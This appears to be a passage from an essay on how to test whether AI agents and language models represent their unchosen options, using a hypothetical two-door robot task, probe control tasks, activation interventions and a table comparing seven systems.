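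The chimpanzees' behaviour with the two containers suggests another test, which doesn't require access to the activations. Suppose that half of all copper boxes are now empty and that silver boxes still hold 4 tokens. The red door is worth 5 tokens on average, so it is still the better first choice. But the blue door will lock as soon as the robot goes through the red one, unless the robot pays one token to wedge it open. With the wedge, the robot can come back for the silver box if the copper box is empty, which raises its average earnings from 5 tokens to 6. A robot that guesses the copper box is full and treats that guess as fact has no reason to pay for the wedge.

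The robot must not have been trained with wedges, because rewards alone could teach it to pay for them. If a language model controls the robot, its training data also included a lot of advice about keeping one's options open. The researcher should therefore also offer the robot a wedge for a door it can't go through even when the door is open. If it pays for that wedge too, it is probably just following the advice.

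### What probes and interventions can show

Several of these tests depend on finding the state that marks a door as open. Researchers usually look for such states with probes, but a probe with enough capacity can learn almost any labels. Its success may therefore depend more on that capacity than on the information in the activations (Hewitt and Liang, 2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*).

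Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, in which the researcher gives each input a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, each word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe detects locked doors with 95% accuracy and learns random labels for the rooms with 60% accuracy, while another scores 97% and 92%. The first has a selectivity of 35 points and the second only 5, so the second may have memorized the rooms. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

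Other researchers have criticized how control tasks are built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same tag, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorize a list of words, which is unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, even though other tests suggested it was selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain what a random task requires. If activations identify a word, they also determine its random tag, because each word has only one.

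More specific controls can help. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probes predicted which activations would recover a correct answer if copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting only their position. The researchers therefore trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The probes trained on the true labels did better in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher studying the two-door robot could similarly shuffle the labels "open" and "locked" among rooms with the same layout.

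Even a highly selective probe cannot show that the robot uses the information to choose, or that the state is more than a forecast of what the robot will do. A probe's failure also does not show that the information is absent, because another probe might find it.

An intervention can show that a state affects the choice, but if a researcher adds a signal for "blue" and the robot goes blue, the signal may only have pushed the robot in that direction. A better test is to make the same change in two situations where its content should have opposite effects. For example, the researcher could use a second room, where the blue door leads to a gold box, and copy the robot's state about what is behind that door into the robot in the original room. This should lower the probability of going blue from 0.88 to 0.12 if the robot has read that silver boxes now hold 16 tokens, and raise it from 0.12 to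 0.88 if it has instead read that gold boxes do.

A signal that only favoured or discouraged the blue door would move the probability in the same direction both times. A reversal would therefore be good evidence that the state is about what lies behind the door and that the robot uses it accordingly. The interventions that sent the Sokoban agent on a longer route and those that steered Llama towards another answer did not include such a reversal.

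Interventions can also mislead, because an artificial signal may put a network into a state that never occurs naturally. Copying activations from a real run is safer.

### The seven systems side by side

In the table below, "shown" means an experiment or the system's design gives good evidence of meeting the requirement for at least some unchosen actions. "Suggested" means there is some evidence, but another explanation remains plausible. "Absent" means neither the outputs nor the training supplies a state that would meet the requirement, or a test found the expected effects of such a state missing. "Untested" means no experiment has yet given direct evidence either way.

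| System | Content | Outcome | Use | Availability | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with only action probabilities | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Absent | Absent |
| Deep Q-network | Shown | Shown | Shown | Absent | Absent |
| Leela's policy network without search | Shown | Suggested | Shown | Untested | Suggested |
| Sokoban agent | Shown | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
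| Language model choosing tokens and answers | Suggested | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Language model with unused routes or rhymes | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Untested | Untested |
| Language model that states its options | Suggested | Untested | Untested | Suggested | Untested |

Some of these marks depend on assumptions. The first row assumes an entropy bonus. The second assumes that one number is enough to meet the outcome requirement, and that the code picking the highest value is part of the agent. In the sixth row, the evidence for use comes only from rhymes.

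The systems are most alike in that no experiment has shown availability or ownership in any of them. The game-playing networks often have little need for either, because masks remove impossible moves and an agent that plays alone has only its own options to represent. The Sokoban agent is the main exception on availability, since its network marks some paths as blocked. Language models do need to tell their own options from other people's, but the best evidence that they can comes from Lindsey's experiments, which concern words already written.

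The systems differ more in which alternatives they represent and in how much detail. The deep Q-network represents every action, but with only one number for each. Leela's network and the Sokoban agent represent more detail, but only about a few strong moves or competing routes. The evidence from rhyming concerns a single unused word.

Language models also have the most untested entries, although they are the only systems in the table that could read the messages about the boxes.
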